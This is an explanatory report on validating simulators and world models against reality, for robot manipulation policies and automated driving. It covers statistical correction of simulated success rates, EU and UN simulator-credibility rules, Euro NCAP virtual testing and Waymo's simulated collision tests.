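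In *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), seven world models did much worse. The main comparison used 20 two-armed tasks and five policies, with a physics simulator called RoboTwin standing in for reality. The best world model's success rates had an average correlation of 0.60 with RoboTwin's, and two models had negative correlations. Repeating the tests in RoboTwin gave results that had a correlation of 0.94 with the first set, so chance explains little of the disagreement. One reason the correlations were low is that Zhang and colleagues calculated them separately for each task, whereas averaging a policy's results over many tasks can hide errors that cancel out.

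A world model can also misrepresent how a policy fails. In one block-sorting task, a policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of the reference runs. In one world model's simulated runs, that figure was 6%, and most failures happened later, when the robot put a block down. An engineer relying on that model would have tried to fix the wrong movement.

The most serious errors for a safety claim involved small changes to a scene. Zhang and colleagues selected 60 pairs of similar conditions that produced sharply different success rates for the same policy. The world models understated the difference in 95% of the comparisons. For example, rotating a bottle by 20 degrees reduced one policy's success rate from 100% to zero. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 points. A developer using any of them would have concluded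 that the policy still worked after the rotation.

### Correcting the simulated success rate

Real trials can measure a robot's real success rate, but measuring it precisely takes many of them. A rate measured in 100 trials can have a margin of error of ten percentage points either way, according to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), and robotics researchers often run only 20 to 40. SureSim, a method from *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. It uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that corrects a large set of easily produced predictions with a small set of trusted measurements.

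In its simplest form, the calculation is

estimated real success = simulated success + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired trials.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated runs. The testers also run 100 paired trials, in which it succeeds 78 times in simulation and 70 times in reality. The real success rate in these trials is 8 points lower, so the testers estimate the robot's overall real success rate as 80 − 8 = 72%.

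The precision depends on how often the two results in a pair disagree. Suppose 12 of the 100 pairs disagree, with the robot succeeding only in simulation in ten and only in reality in two. The differences, each −1, 0 or +1, then have a variance of 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136. The standard error of the average difference is √(0.1136/100), or 3.37 percentage points. The success rate in the 10,000 simulated runs has a standard error of 0.4 points, which raises the total to √(3.37² + 0.4²), or about 3.4 points.

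The 100 real trials alone would give an estimate of 70% with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 points. Reducing that to 3.4 points without simulation would take about 182 real trials. The simulator therefore replaces about 82 real trials, even though it overstates the robot's success.

More simulated runs would hardly help. A million would remove almost all of the 0.4-point error but leave the 3.37 points from the paired trials. Only more paired trials or a simulator whose results match reality more often can reduce that part.

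If simulated and real results often disagree, the correction makes the estimate worse. In the next table, the robot still succeeds in 78 of 100 simulated trials and 70 of 100 real ones, and only the number of disagreements changes.

| Pairs that disagree | Standard error of the corrected estimate | Standard error of the real trials alone |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.4 points | 4.6 points |
| 22 | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
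| 30 | 5.4 points | 4.6 points |
| 38 | 6.1 points | 4.6 points |

With 22 disagreements, the simulated runs no longer make the estimate more precise, and with more than 22 they make it less precise. The last row is close to what would happen if the paired results were unrelated. The estimate is still right on average in every row because the correction removes the simulator's bias, but when disagreements are frequent, the testers would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator.

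### What SureSim saved in practice

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on two policies for a robot arm, using about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each trial from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on the other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose policy fine-tuned on seven objects. Each analysis used 60 paired results and several hundred to about 2,100 additional simulated ones.

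| Test | Correlation of paired scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The correlations here compare individual trials of one policy, while the earlier ones compared the average success of different policies. This is a stricter test, because a simulator can predict which policy is better without predicting which objects a given policy will drop.

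In the first two tests, the differences varied less than the real scores, so the correction helped. The saving was smaller than expected from the variances alone because SureSim's confidence intervals are valid for small samples without assuming a normal distribution, which makes them wider. In the third test, π0's average real score was 0.983, which left almost no variation for the simulator to predict. Paired trials are therefore least helpful for the very reliable systems that most need an accurate failure rate.

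If testers calculate the interval both with and without simulation and report the narrower one, the stated confidence will be too high. Badithela and colleagues offer a version of the method that corrects for this by dividing the permitted chance of error between the two intervals in advance.

Others have since developed the approach. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same correction to scenes rebuilt with Gaussian splatting. In *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, Chen and Weng (2026) combine simulators with real trials, and their result stays valid whenever the testers decide to stop. An ordinary confidence interval would overstate the confidence if testers stopped as soon as the results looked good. Chen and Weng demonstrate their method on synthetic data.

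### What the correction assumes

The paired trials have to be a random sample of the conditions in which the robot will work. Suppose 30% of the items in a warehouse are transparent bottles and the rest are cardboard boxes, but the testers use only boxes in the paired trials because boxes are easier to reset. If the simulator overstates success by 2 points for boxes and 30 points for bottles, its average error in the warehouse is about 10 points. The testers would subtract only 2, leaving the estimate about 8 points too high.

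The additional simulated runs have to represent the same conditions as the real trials. Badithela and colleagues could not fully do this because they had no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models. They took the additional objects from an online library and removed those unlike anything in their real set. With four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.82 in simulation on digital copies of the real objects but 0.77 on the library objects. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, compared with an average of 0.825 in the real trials. The difference may be due to chance, or the library objects may have been harder to pick up.

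The robot must also stay the same, including its policy, cameras and gripper. *Physical AI* points out that even changing how often the policy issues commands alters the system under test. Suppose engineers update the policy in the earlier example and its simulated success rises from 80% to 90%. Subtracting the old 8-point correction would give an estimated real success rate of 82%. But if the new policy has learned to exploit unrealistically sticky contact in the simulated gripper, as the navigation policies exploited sliding, its real success rate may not have risen. The old pairs contain no information about this, so the engineers need new paired trials with the updated policy.

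## Rules for accepting simulation: NASA, the EU, the UN and Euro NCAP

A regulator has to decide from someone else's evidence whether a simulator predicts well enough. Several organisations have written rules about what that evidence must contain, including NASA, which wrote its rules after losing a space shuttle.

A piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing during its launch on 16 January 2003. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers used an equation called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam had penetrated the wing's heat-resistant tiles. The largest pieces of foam in Crater's test data were about 3 cubic inches. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later estimated that the piece that hit the wing was about 400 times larger.

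Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this, partly because the equation had overestimated the damage in tests with small debris. But nobody had tested whether it overestimated the damage from a piece 400 times larger, so their decision to discount the prediction was as far outside the validated range as the prediction itself. Crater also covered only the tiles, whereas the foam had broken through the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

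In 2008, partly in response to the accident, NASA issued a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009. Engineers rate a model from 0 to 4 on eight factors: verification, validation, the quality of the input data, the uncertainty of the results, their robustness to changes in the inputs, the model's history of use, its management, and the qualifications of the people involved. The history of use includes how closely the present use resembles earlier ones, which for Crater would have drawn attention to the size of the foam. The ratings show a decision-maker how well supported a result is, but each programme decides how much support to require.

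### What a manufacturer must document in the EU

European rules for driverless vehicles require much of the same evidence. The European Commission's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems sets out principles for judging simulators in Part 4 of Annex III. Manufacturers need simulation because safety targets are demanding. The regulation suggests, as an example, a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that directly would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 vehicles running day and night. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) emphasises that the figure is only an example and that manufacturers may justify a different measure.

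Part 4 defines credibility through five properties:

- capability: what the simulator can do, and the risks of using it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces the target data
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability: the training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: how well it suits the ODD and the assessment of the ADS

The assessment ends by defining the "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the simulator as evidence. To support it, the manufacturer documents five subjects.

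| Subject | What the manufacturer documents | Example for a braking simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Changes in each release, the software and hardware used, and the internal review that accepted it | Which version of the tyre model produced each stopping distance |
| Team expertise | Why it trusts the people who validate the simulator and those who use it | Training on which road surfaces the tyre model covers |
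| Analysis and description | Purpose, assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty | A note that the model treats every road as flat |
| Data pedigree | The origin and quality of the data, and how engineers used them to calibrate the model | The number of measured stops and the error of the speed sensor |
| Verification, validation and uncertainty | Checks of the code, comparisons with real measurements, and the likely error in the results | Measured and simulated stops from the same speeds |

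The depth of a simulation tool's assessment depends on how severely people could be hurt if the tool is wrong and how much its results influence the ADS. Some tools clearly need a full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides about the rest.

The rules on management require the manufacturer to store every simulator version that it used to produce data for certification. Simulators change as often as the software they test, and a result is hard to interpret if nobody can tell which version produced it. The manufacturer may reuse documents and results from an earlier credibility assessment. This saves work when only the display software has changed, but the earlier results may no longer apply if engineers have replaced the sensor model.

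The authority has little power to judge expertise. The manufacturer has to show how it applies ISO 9001, a general quality management standard, or something similar, to ensure that its staff are competent, but the regulation bars the authority from replacing the manufacturer's judgement of their expertise with its own. An assessor can ask for training records but apparently cannot conclude that the team is too inexperienced to recognise when it has left the simulator's valid range, which was part of the problem with Crater.

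Part 4 also does not expressly require manufacturers to calibrate and validate a model on different data, although they must document the data used for each. If engineers adjust a tyre model until it reproduces 30 measured stops and then validate it against the same 30, the close match shows mainly that the adjustment worked. The navigation researchers who tuned Habitat on the same nine policies they reported had this problem. An assessor can find such overlap if the documents are detailed enough.

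Simulators that use random numbers must be able to repeat a run exactly, and the manufacturer must measure how much their results vary. These requirements make failures easier to investigate, but they do not remove all variation between runs, some of which can come from outside the simulator, as in the GoMentum experiment.

The manufacturer collects all this in a "simulation handbook", delivers it with the corresponding simulator release and keeps it up to date as long as the simulator is in use.

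### From errors in the model to a safety margin

Verification establishes that the simulator computes what its designers intended. Engineers look for logical errors in the code, compare results with exact solutions where these exist, and search widely for combinations of inputs that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic. Such a search might have revealed that Habitat measured some routes straight through walls.

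Engineers also have to estimate numerical errors. A simulator calculates motion in steps, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 centimetres in 0.01 seconds but 69 centimetres in 0.05 seconds. If the simulator checks for contact only once per step, it could miss a light collision at the longer step and record a near miss. A standard test is to shorten the step and see whether the result changes.

Sensitivity analysis then identifies the inputs that most affect the result. For example, if a car brakes from 50 km/h at 8 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds, it travels 4.2 metres during the delay and 12.1 metres while braking, 16.2 in total. Reducing the deceleration by 10% adds 1.3 metres, and lengthening the delay by 0.1 seconds adds 1.4 metres. Engineers should therefore measure both carefully. The car's paint colour does not affect this calculation, though it could matter in a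 test of another car's camera.

The regulation next requires the manufacturer to estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, and to calculate its combined effect on the results. Suppose the standard error is 5% for the deceleration and 0.05 seconds for the delay. These errors contribute 0.60 and 0.69 metres to the uncertainty in the stopping distance. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard error is √(0.60² + 0.69²), or about 0.9 metres.

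The manufacturer must add a safety margin that depends on this uncertainty, but the regulation does not specify how large the margin must be. The simulated car has a calculated stopping distance of 16.2 metres, but with a margin of two standard errors it could count as stopping in time only for a pedestrian at least 18.1 metres ahead.

Uncertainty about the structure of the model is harder to include in such a sum. If the model has no term for a wet road, varying its parameters will not show the effect of water. The regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches where possible. The PeVi experiment showed how much two simulators can disagree. But different models can omit the same thing, so comparing them does not put an upper limit on the uncertainty.

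### How close is close enough

Validation compares the simulator with reality. The regulation allows many measures, including detection rates, speeds over time and the moment the car starts braking. The manufacturer can validate the models of the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings separately, test combinations of them, compare the whole simulator with the real system, or use several of these approaches. Errors are easier to diagnose when the models are checked separately, but separate checks can miss errors that appear only when the parts interact, such as a slightly late detection that leads to a much later decision to brake.

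Unlike the FAA's flight simulator tables, the regulation does not set fixed tolerances. The manufacturer chooses the threshold for agreement during its own analysis of the simulator and must justify it as "acceptable for the test objective".

This freedom is justified because the accuracy a simulator needs depends on what is being tested. Testing a parking system as it approaches a wall requires accuracy to a few centimetres, while testing whether a lorry changes lanes too often on a motorway does not. For camera images, nobody yet knows what tolerance would be right. If the rules had set numerical limits in 2022, manufacturers might have had to meet limits that had little to do with safety.

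But this freedom also lets a manufacturer adjust the threshold to fit the result. Suppose it plans to accept errors of up to 0.5 metres in stopping distance and then measures errors of up to 0.9 metres. It could improve the tyre model or argue that 1 metre is acceptable. The regulation makes choosing the threshold part of the analysis, which logically comes before validation, but does not require the manufacturer to register the threshold with the authority beforehand. Two manufacturers could also validate similar simulators to very different standards, and an authority would have no common figure for comparing them.

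The regulation's term "correlation threshold" could mislead anyone who took it literally. As with the robots' success rates, simulated stopping distances could correlate perfectly with the real ones and still all be too short. An authority would learn more by asking how large an error it would take to reverse the verdict.

### Scenarios beyond those validated

The manufacturer also has to list the scenarios it used to validate the simulator and the limits of their parameters. These scenarios should cover as many as possible of the conditions in which the manufacturer will use the simulator. The regulation also requires the selection to be sufficient that the simulator "will perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope", which is much harder to achieve.

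It is more reasonable to read this as requiring the manufacturer to explain why the scenarios it checked are informative about the others. Read literally, it would require a finite set of comparisons to establish accuracy everywhere else. It would also make an envelope unnecessary, because the tool would have to perform equally well outside its validated range.

That explanation can be better when the simulated cases are closer to the tested ones. Suppose engineers have compared the simulator with track tests of adults crossing at 3, 5 and 7 km/h in dry daylight. They can interpolate for an adult at 6 km/h, and nothing in the physics of braking suggests that the result would be surprising. A child running at 12 km/h is outside the tested speeds, and is shorter and moves differently. An adult crossing at dusk is within the tested speeds, but every test was in daylight. The engineers might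 have good evidence that the simulator models the brakes correctly in all these cases, but no evidence about how the camera model behaves at dusk.

The rules for automatic landing handle extrapolation better, because they set conditions for extending results from a 12-knot crosswind to 15 knots. The EU regulation sets no comparable conditions for driving. An authority could impose its own by asking for a few track tests just outside the validated range and having the manufacturer submit the simulator's predictions before the tests.

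The guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues, written by the Commission's research centre with experts from its motor-vehicle working group, offers manufacturers methods for meeting these requirements and two ways to express a simulator's credibility. It is voluntary and cannot add obligations. The regulation defines validation as a comparison with the real world, but the guidance uses a weaker definition. It allows the "referent", the thing with which engineers compare the simulator, to be the real system, a similar system or a more detailed model. Comparison with a detailed model can be useful for a fast, simplified simulator, but it shows that the simulator matches the real system only if the detailed model does.

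### What the authority tests for itself

EU type-approval may use simulation, track tests and public-road driving, but the authority may not base it "solely on computer simulations". The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, except any that do not apply to the vehicle's ODD. The tests include keeping to a lane for at least five minutes, responding to a vehicle that cuts in, and avoiding a pedestrian target crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist target crossing at 15 km/h. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and other parameters, so the manufacturer cannot prepare only for a known set of cases.

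These tests check the vehicle directly. They could also check the simulator if the manufacturer had to predict each result, but Part 4 does not require this. Under Part 4, the authority must assess the manufacturer's documents and "may" physically test the complete simulator. An authority could therefore see a car stop safely for every dummy on the track and still know little about whether the thousands of simulated encounters in the application are accurate.

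*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March without changing Part 4. It added requirements for automated valet parking, in preparation for lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations a year on such vehicles. Valet parking is limited to 30 km/h. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing the valet parking tests, but the manufacturer still sets the threshold for the simulator's accuracy.

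### UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

The United Nations has produced two sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without type-approval, such as the United States.

Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States, established GTR 26 by consensus vote on 24 June 2026, with three abstentions, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. The vote does not by itself make the GTR law anywhere. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the GTR, and must explain why in writing if it decides it cannot.

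Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the draft on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, and would then take effect at the end of January 2027. It would not bind a country that objects in time.

Both texts make the manufacturer's own safety argument central. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the standard as freedom from unreasonable risk and driving at least as well as a competent and careful human. The draft set no single numerical measure for meeting it, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the UN's vehicle-regulation forum in March that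 the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

GTR 26 requires manufacturers to validate the ADS through virtual, track and real-world testing. Two weeks before the vote, the drafters proposed adding a paragraph that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain (GlobalAutoRegs summarises the changes). This is a sensible minimum, and it would have applied to Crater. But manufacturers can only list the limitations they know about. A manufacturer that has never compared simulated and real spray, for example, may not know that its lidar model doesn't distinguish drizzle from dry air.

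The UN rules also provide for confirmatory testing, in which an assessor checks the manufacturer's claims. GlobalAutoRegs summarises an explanation of this part of Regulation 185 that the European Commission proposed in April 2026. The assessor can choose scenarios from the safety case and the description of the system, and can test within the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. The tests may be virtual if they are within the simulator's scope and capability.

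Virtual tests let an assessor try many more cases than a track would allow, including dangerous ones outside the ODD. An assessor who enters new parameters can discover that the manufacturer chose only favourable scenarios. But if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, any error in it will affect the assessor's results as well as the manufacturer's. The assessor would need a physical test or an independent simulator validated on wet roads to expose the faulty tyre model in the wet-road example.

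### Guidance that may arrive after the regulation

Because these rules depend so much on judgement, authorities need guidance to apply them consistently. A working group has been drafting a document that puts explanations and examples alongside the regulatory text. An early version, GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), covered safety cases, confirmatory testing and the credibility of simulation.

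Some countries wanted to finish the guidance early, but others thought changing the timetable could disrupt their national consultations. The experts settled nearly 60 requests for changes in July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the UN forum was to consider the revised text in November and could adopt it in March 2027. If Regulation 185 takes effect on schedule, authorities could begin to apply it about six weeks before the forum adopts the guidance.

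The regulation also needs some revision. A British paper from September 2026 identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirements. Its options for the assessment section were to align, simplify or remove it. In October, a European Commission paper listed open questions about credibility and testing, including how to judge whether tests are suitable for the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs lists both papers among the preparations for a second phase of work, which opens in The Hague on 7 December and is due to deliver proposed amendments by January 2029.

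For the second phase, Japan has proposed considering whether end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making, need their own requirements. It noted concerns about reproducing their behaviour and finding the causes of accidents. Testing these systems in simulation also requires sufficiently realistic camera images. A tester can give conventional planning software a list of nearby objects and skip the cameras, but a model that goes directly from camera images to steering doesn't use such a list.

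The United States is preparing its own guidance. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The updated version may include a chapter on advanced testing methods.

### Should simulation replace physical tests elsewhere?

The UN forum is also considering whether to let manufacturers use simulation in place of physical tests under other vehicle rules. A proposal from August 2025 would allow this for the emergency brakes of heavy vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R131* (2025)). That November, France proposed a general guideline on virtual testing for approvals (GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2025)). The UN regulation on driver-assistance systems already has an annex on the credibility of simulators, listed in the contents published by EUR-Lex.

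With one general set of rules, manufacturers would not have to justify the same simulator in several ways. At workshops in spring 2026, most participants wanted to base these rules on the new automated-driving regulation instead of the older one on emergency braking in cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They also wanted virtual testing to remain an optional alternative to physical tests.

By the autumn, Britain and the European Commission had drafted a proposal based on Regulation 185, while OICA, the international association of car manufacturers, had presented another approach, which it calls multi-layer. The participants had still not settled the definitions, the levels of credibility, how to treat uncertainty and safety margins, or what qualifications authorities and test laboratories need. GlobalAutoRegs reports plans for a small drafting group and another workshop in January.

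These open questions matter more when a simulation replaces a test than when it supplements one. In an application for a driverless vehicle, the simulated results are one part of a safety case, and the vehicle also has to pass tests on a track. If a manufacturer simulates an emergency-braking test instead of performing it, an error in the simulator can lead directly to a wrong approval. But a simulation of a single prescribed test is much easier to validate than a simulation of city traffic. The speeds, the target and the pass criterion are fixed, so the manufacturer can make physical runs close to the limit and show that the simulator predicts their results.

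### Euro NCAP's physical checks

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, checks a manufacturer's predictions by testing a sample of them. An early example is its pedestrian assessment, in which a laboratory fires a dummy head at the front of the car. The bonnet and windscreen have too many possible impact points for the laboratory to test them all, so since 2013 manufacturers have been able to supply a predicted score for every point. Euro NCAP tests a random selection of points and multiplies the predicted total by the ratio of measured to predicted scores at those points.

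Suppose a manufacturer predicts a total of 150 points, including 8 for the sampled locations. If those locations score only 7.2 in the laboratory, the ratio is 0.9 and the car receives 135 points. The method resembles the correction of robot success rates with paired trials, and it gives manufacturers a reason to predict honestly, since an inflated prediction lowers the ratio. However, the sample is small. Even if ten random checks all match, the true rate of mismatches could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. That uncertainty may be acceptable for a consumer rating, where an error might change a car's score by a few points, but it is far too large to support a claim about rare failures.

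Euro NCAP has since introduced virtual testing of how well cars protect occupants in crashes, beginning with impacts on the side of the car farther from the occupant. The manufacturer runs the simulations, because it owns the detailed model of the car and usually wants to keep it confidential. Euro NCAP compares a simulation with a physical test of the same crash before it relies on simulations of other crashes. Unlike the EU regulation, Euro NCAP's procedure sets numerical criteria in advance for the quality of the simulation and for how closely it must match the physical test.

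The comparison uses ISO/TS 18571, a method for scoring how well two curves agree, such as the measured and simulated acceleration of a dummy's head. How well the simulated curve stays within a band around the measured one has a weight of 0.4 in the score, and timing, size and slope have a weight of 0.2 each. A simulation that scores 0.9 for the band, 0.95 for timing, 0.7 for size and 0.6 for slope gets an overall score of 0.81, which is rated good under the standard. Because all manufacturers use the same formula, none can choose its own measure after seeing the results. The overall score can still hide an important error, such as the low size score in this example, because the risk of injury may depend mainly on the peak.

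Simulated tests of emergency braking, unlike crash simulations, depend on the car's perception. If they use idealised sensors, as in the Volvo comparison, they cannot show how often the real car would overlook a cyclist. Random physical checks help because they use the car's own sensors. If the camera misses the target on the track, the result will not match the prediction, even though the simulation did not model the camera. But the checks cover only the targets, light and weather at the test site, so a car that recognises a standard dummy in daylight may still miss a cyclist in the rain at dusk.

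## Waymo's simulated collision tests and its record on the road

European authorities examine a manufacturer's simulator before they approve its vehicle. The United States has no type-approval, so Waymo largely decides for itself when new software is ready to drive without a human driver. Its safety case combines simulation with hazard analysis, hardware tests and supervised driving. Waymo has described its simulated collision tests in some detail and has since accumulated a large amount of crash data, so the two can be roughly compared.

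### Fatal crashes replayed with Waymo's software

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) studied crashes in Chandler, Arizona, a Phoenix suburb where Waymo was already running a driverless service. State records listed 107 fatal crashes there between 2008 and 2017, and the researchers obtained documents for 92. They excluded roads with speed limits above 45 mph, places without a suitable map, and the roles of motorcyclists, heavy vehicles and others that a Waymo car could not stand in for, which left 72 crashes. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the speeds and paths without knowing who would use the results or why.

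Most crashes had an initiator, who made the first surprising move, and a responder, who had to react to it. For example, a driver who turns left in front of oncoming traffic is the initiator, and the oncoming driver is the responder. The team ran simulations that replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software, 52 times as the initiator and 39 times as the responder.

If Waymo's software replaced a responder who had been speeding, it would keep to the limit, reach the junction a few seconds later and miss the other car by luck. The team therefore shifted the starting position so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. The other vehicle then followed its path without braking or swerving, even if the real driver had tried to avoid the crash.

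Waymo's software avoided all 52 simulated collisions in which it was the initiator. In the 39 where it was the responder, it avoided 32 (82%), made four less severe (10%) and left three unchanged (8%). In the three unchanged collisions, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In the four less severe ones, a driver turned left across its path. The impact speed in one of these four fell from 39 to 13 mph, which cut the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In another, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%.

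The perfect score as initiator is limited evidence of safety. The human initiators had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or pulled out into gaps that were too small. Software that obeys traffic lights and stays in its lane avoids such crashes without any skill in an emergency. As Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge, simulating crashes caused by people also cannot reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

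The responder results depend more on the simulation. In 20 of the 32 avoided crashes, the software needed no hard braking or sharp steering. The human drivers may have been distracted, as the team suggests, but the simulated situations may also have been easier than the real ones. The records rarely described the surrounding traffic, so the simulated car may have had a clear view where the real driver did not.

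The team ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result. No case had a collision in some runs and a miss in others, but all five runs used the same reconstruction, so an error in the estimated speed of the other car would have affected them all.

### An attentive driver as the benchmark

Waymo's routine tests before a driverless launch use many more situations. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company tested its software for San Francisco and central Phoenix. The tests cover only the responder role and assume that the car's equipment is working. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) presents these tests as one of several scenario-based programmes.

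To build the scenarios, engineers combine types of road user, manoeuvre, road layout and traffic control, then discard combinations that the ODD excludes or that could not lead to a conflict. They check the list against police crash databases, studies that film everyday driving, and dashcam footage. These sources also supply realistic speeds. Engineers add more cases from Waymo's own test driving.

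For the two new areas, the engineers started with scenarios from the Chandler area and looked for local differences. In San Francisco, for example, Waymo's cars came across more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds about 50 times as often as in the Chandler area, so the engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the car's path. The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

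In each scenario, Waymo compares its software with a model of a "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict" (NIEON) human driver. Waymo used recordings of attentive human drivers to fit the model's response time as a linear function of how long the surprising event takes to unfold. If the function were 0.4 seconds plus half the duration, for example, the model would take 0.9 seconds to react to a car that swerved into its lane over one second. The constant is smaller for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, so the software has to match a faster driver in those conflicts.

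NIEON is a demanding benchmark in some ways. It models a driver who is always attentive, as no real driver is, and Waymo simulates the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the best outcome. In reconstructed fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it was in the responder role.

The benchmark is lenient in another way, because NIEON starts from the situation that Waymo's software has created. If the software approaches a crossing too fast, the model starts at that speed too. The comparison therefore isolates emergency reactions and provides little evidence about whether the car should have slowed down earlier. The shared starting point also complicates comparisons between releases. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release braked earlier than its predecessor and had more simulated collisions. The earlier braking also changed when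 the model reacted, so the increase relative to the model was only one collision.

To pass, the software must do at least as well as NIEON at avoiding both collisions and events with a significant risk of serious injury. It must do so for vehicles as a whole, for pedestrians and cyclists as a whole, and within each of 35 smaller groups of similar conflicts. The threshold for a significant risk is 5% in a collision between vehicles, 10% for most people outside a car and 1.5% for child pedestrians.

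Grouping the scenarios prevents good results with cars from hiding poor results with cyclists, but within a group, the software's successes can still offset its failures. If NIEON collides in 30 of a group's 200 scenarios and Waymo's software collides in 25, the software passes even if an attentive human would have avoided ten of those 25 collisions.

The scenarios are also not weighted by how often they occur in traffic. Engineers favour cases that distinguish a quick driver from a slow one and include fewer that are very easy or impossible. This makes the test sensitive, but unlike the Michigan method of importance sampling, it cannot produce a crash rate.

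### The check against the test track

All 13,000 scenarios run in simulation, but many contain real sensor data. Most often, Waymo stages a conflict on a closed track, records it with the car's sensors and replays it to new software. Test drivers can stay a safe distance apart because engineers can later move the other vehicle or change its speed in the recording to make the encounter dangerous. When a situation is too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as one involving light rail, Waymo simulates the sensor data as well.

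The simulator also delays each part of the software by the 95th percentile of that part's running time on the road. Without this delay, the simulated car could react faster than the real one. When Waymo repeated the evaluation about ten times, the collision score in a group rarely changed by more than 1.5%.

Before each driverless launch, Waymo runs about 70 of the scenarios on a track with the same software. It accepts the simulator if simulation produces at least as many collisions as the track and if, in most scenarios, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. A simulated car that is further ahead has usually braked later, so both conditions are meant to ensure that the simulator errs towards false alarms.

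This guards against false confidence, but only weakly, because it compares totals. If the simulator predicted six collisions and the track tests produced five, the first condition would hold even if no scenario ended in a collision in both. Kusano and colleagues report that the simulator is conservative but do not publish the simulated and track results for each scenario.

Even if all 70 verdicts matched and Waymo had chosen the scenarios at random, up to about 4% of the simulator's verdicts, or more than 500 of the 13,000, could still be wrong at 95% confidence. The choice is also not random. The real car may hit the target, so the track tests use soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists. They therefore provide little direct evidence about the 52% of scenarios that involve other vehicles.

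### Newer models of drivers and surroundings

Waymo still seems to use the same basic method. SAE, an engineering society, scheduled *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) for publication in April, with an abstract that closely follows the 2022 one. But Waymo has introduced newer models of the human driver and the surroundings.

In June, Waymo (2026) presented ReD ("Reference Driver"), a successor to NIEON, which it developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD uses active inference, a theory that people continually predict what will happen and act on those predictions. Waymo describes ReD as a more realistic model of a careful, competent driver and uses it to assess how well its software avoids crashes. A new reference driver can change the pass mark, so results against ReD and NIEON are not directly comparable.

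The other addition is a generative world model, which Waymo announced in February. According to Waymo (2026), it adapts Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a model trained on a large and varied collection of videos, to produce matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users, or send the simulated car along a route the recorded car never took. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation that includes lidar data.

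Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. Such scenes can help engineers find faults, but they are much weaker evidence that the car would cope, because Waymo may have no real lidar recording of an elephant to compare with the generated one. Waymo has plenty of recordings of ordinary streets, but the announcement gives no measurements of how closely the generated data match them or how often the software behaves the same way with both.

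### What the simulated tests take for granted

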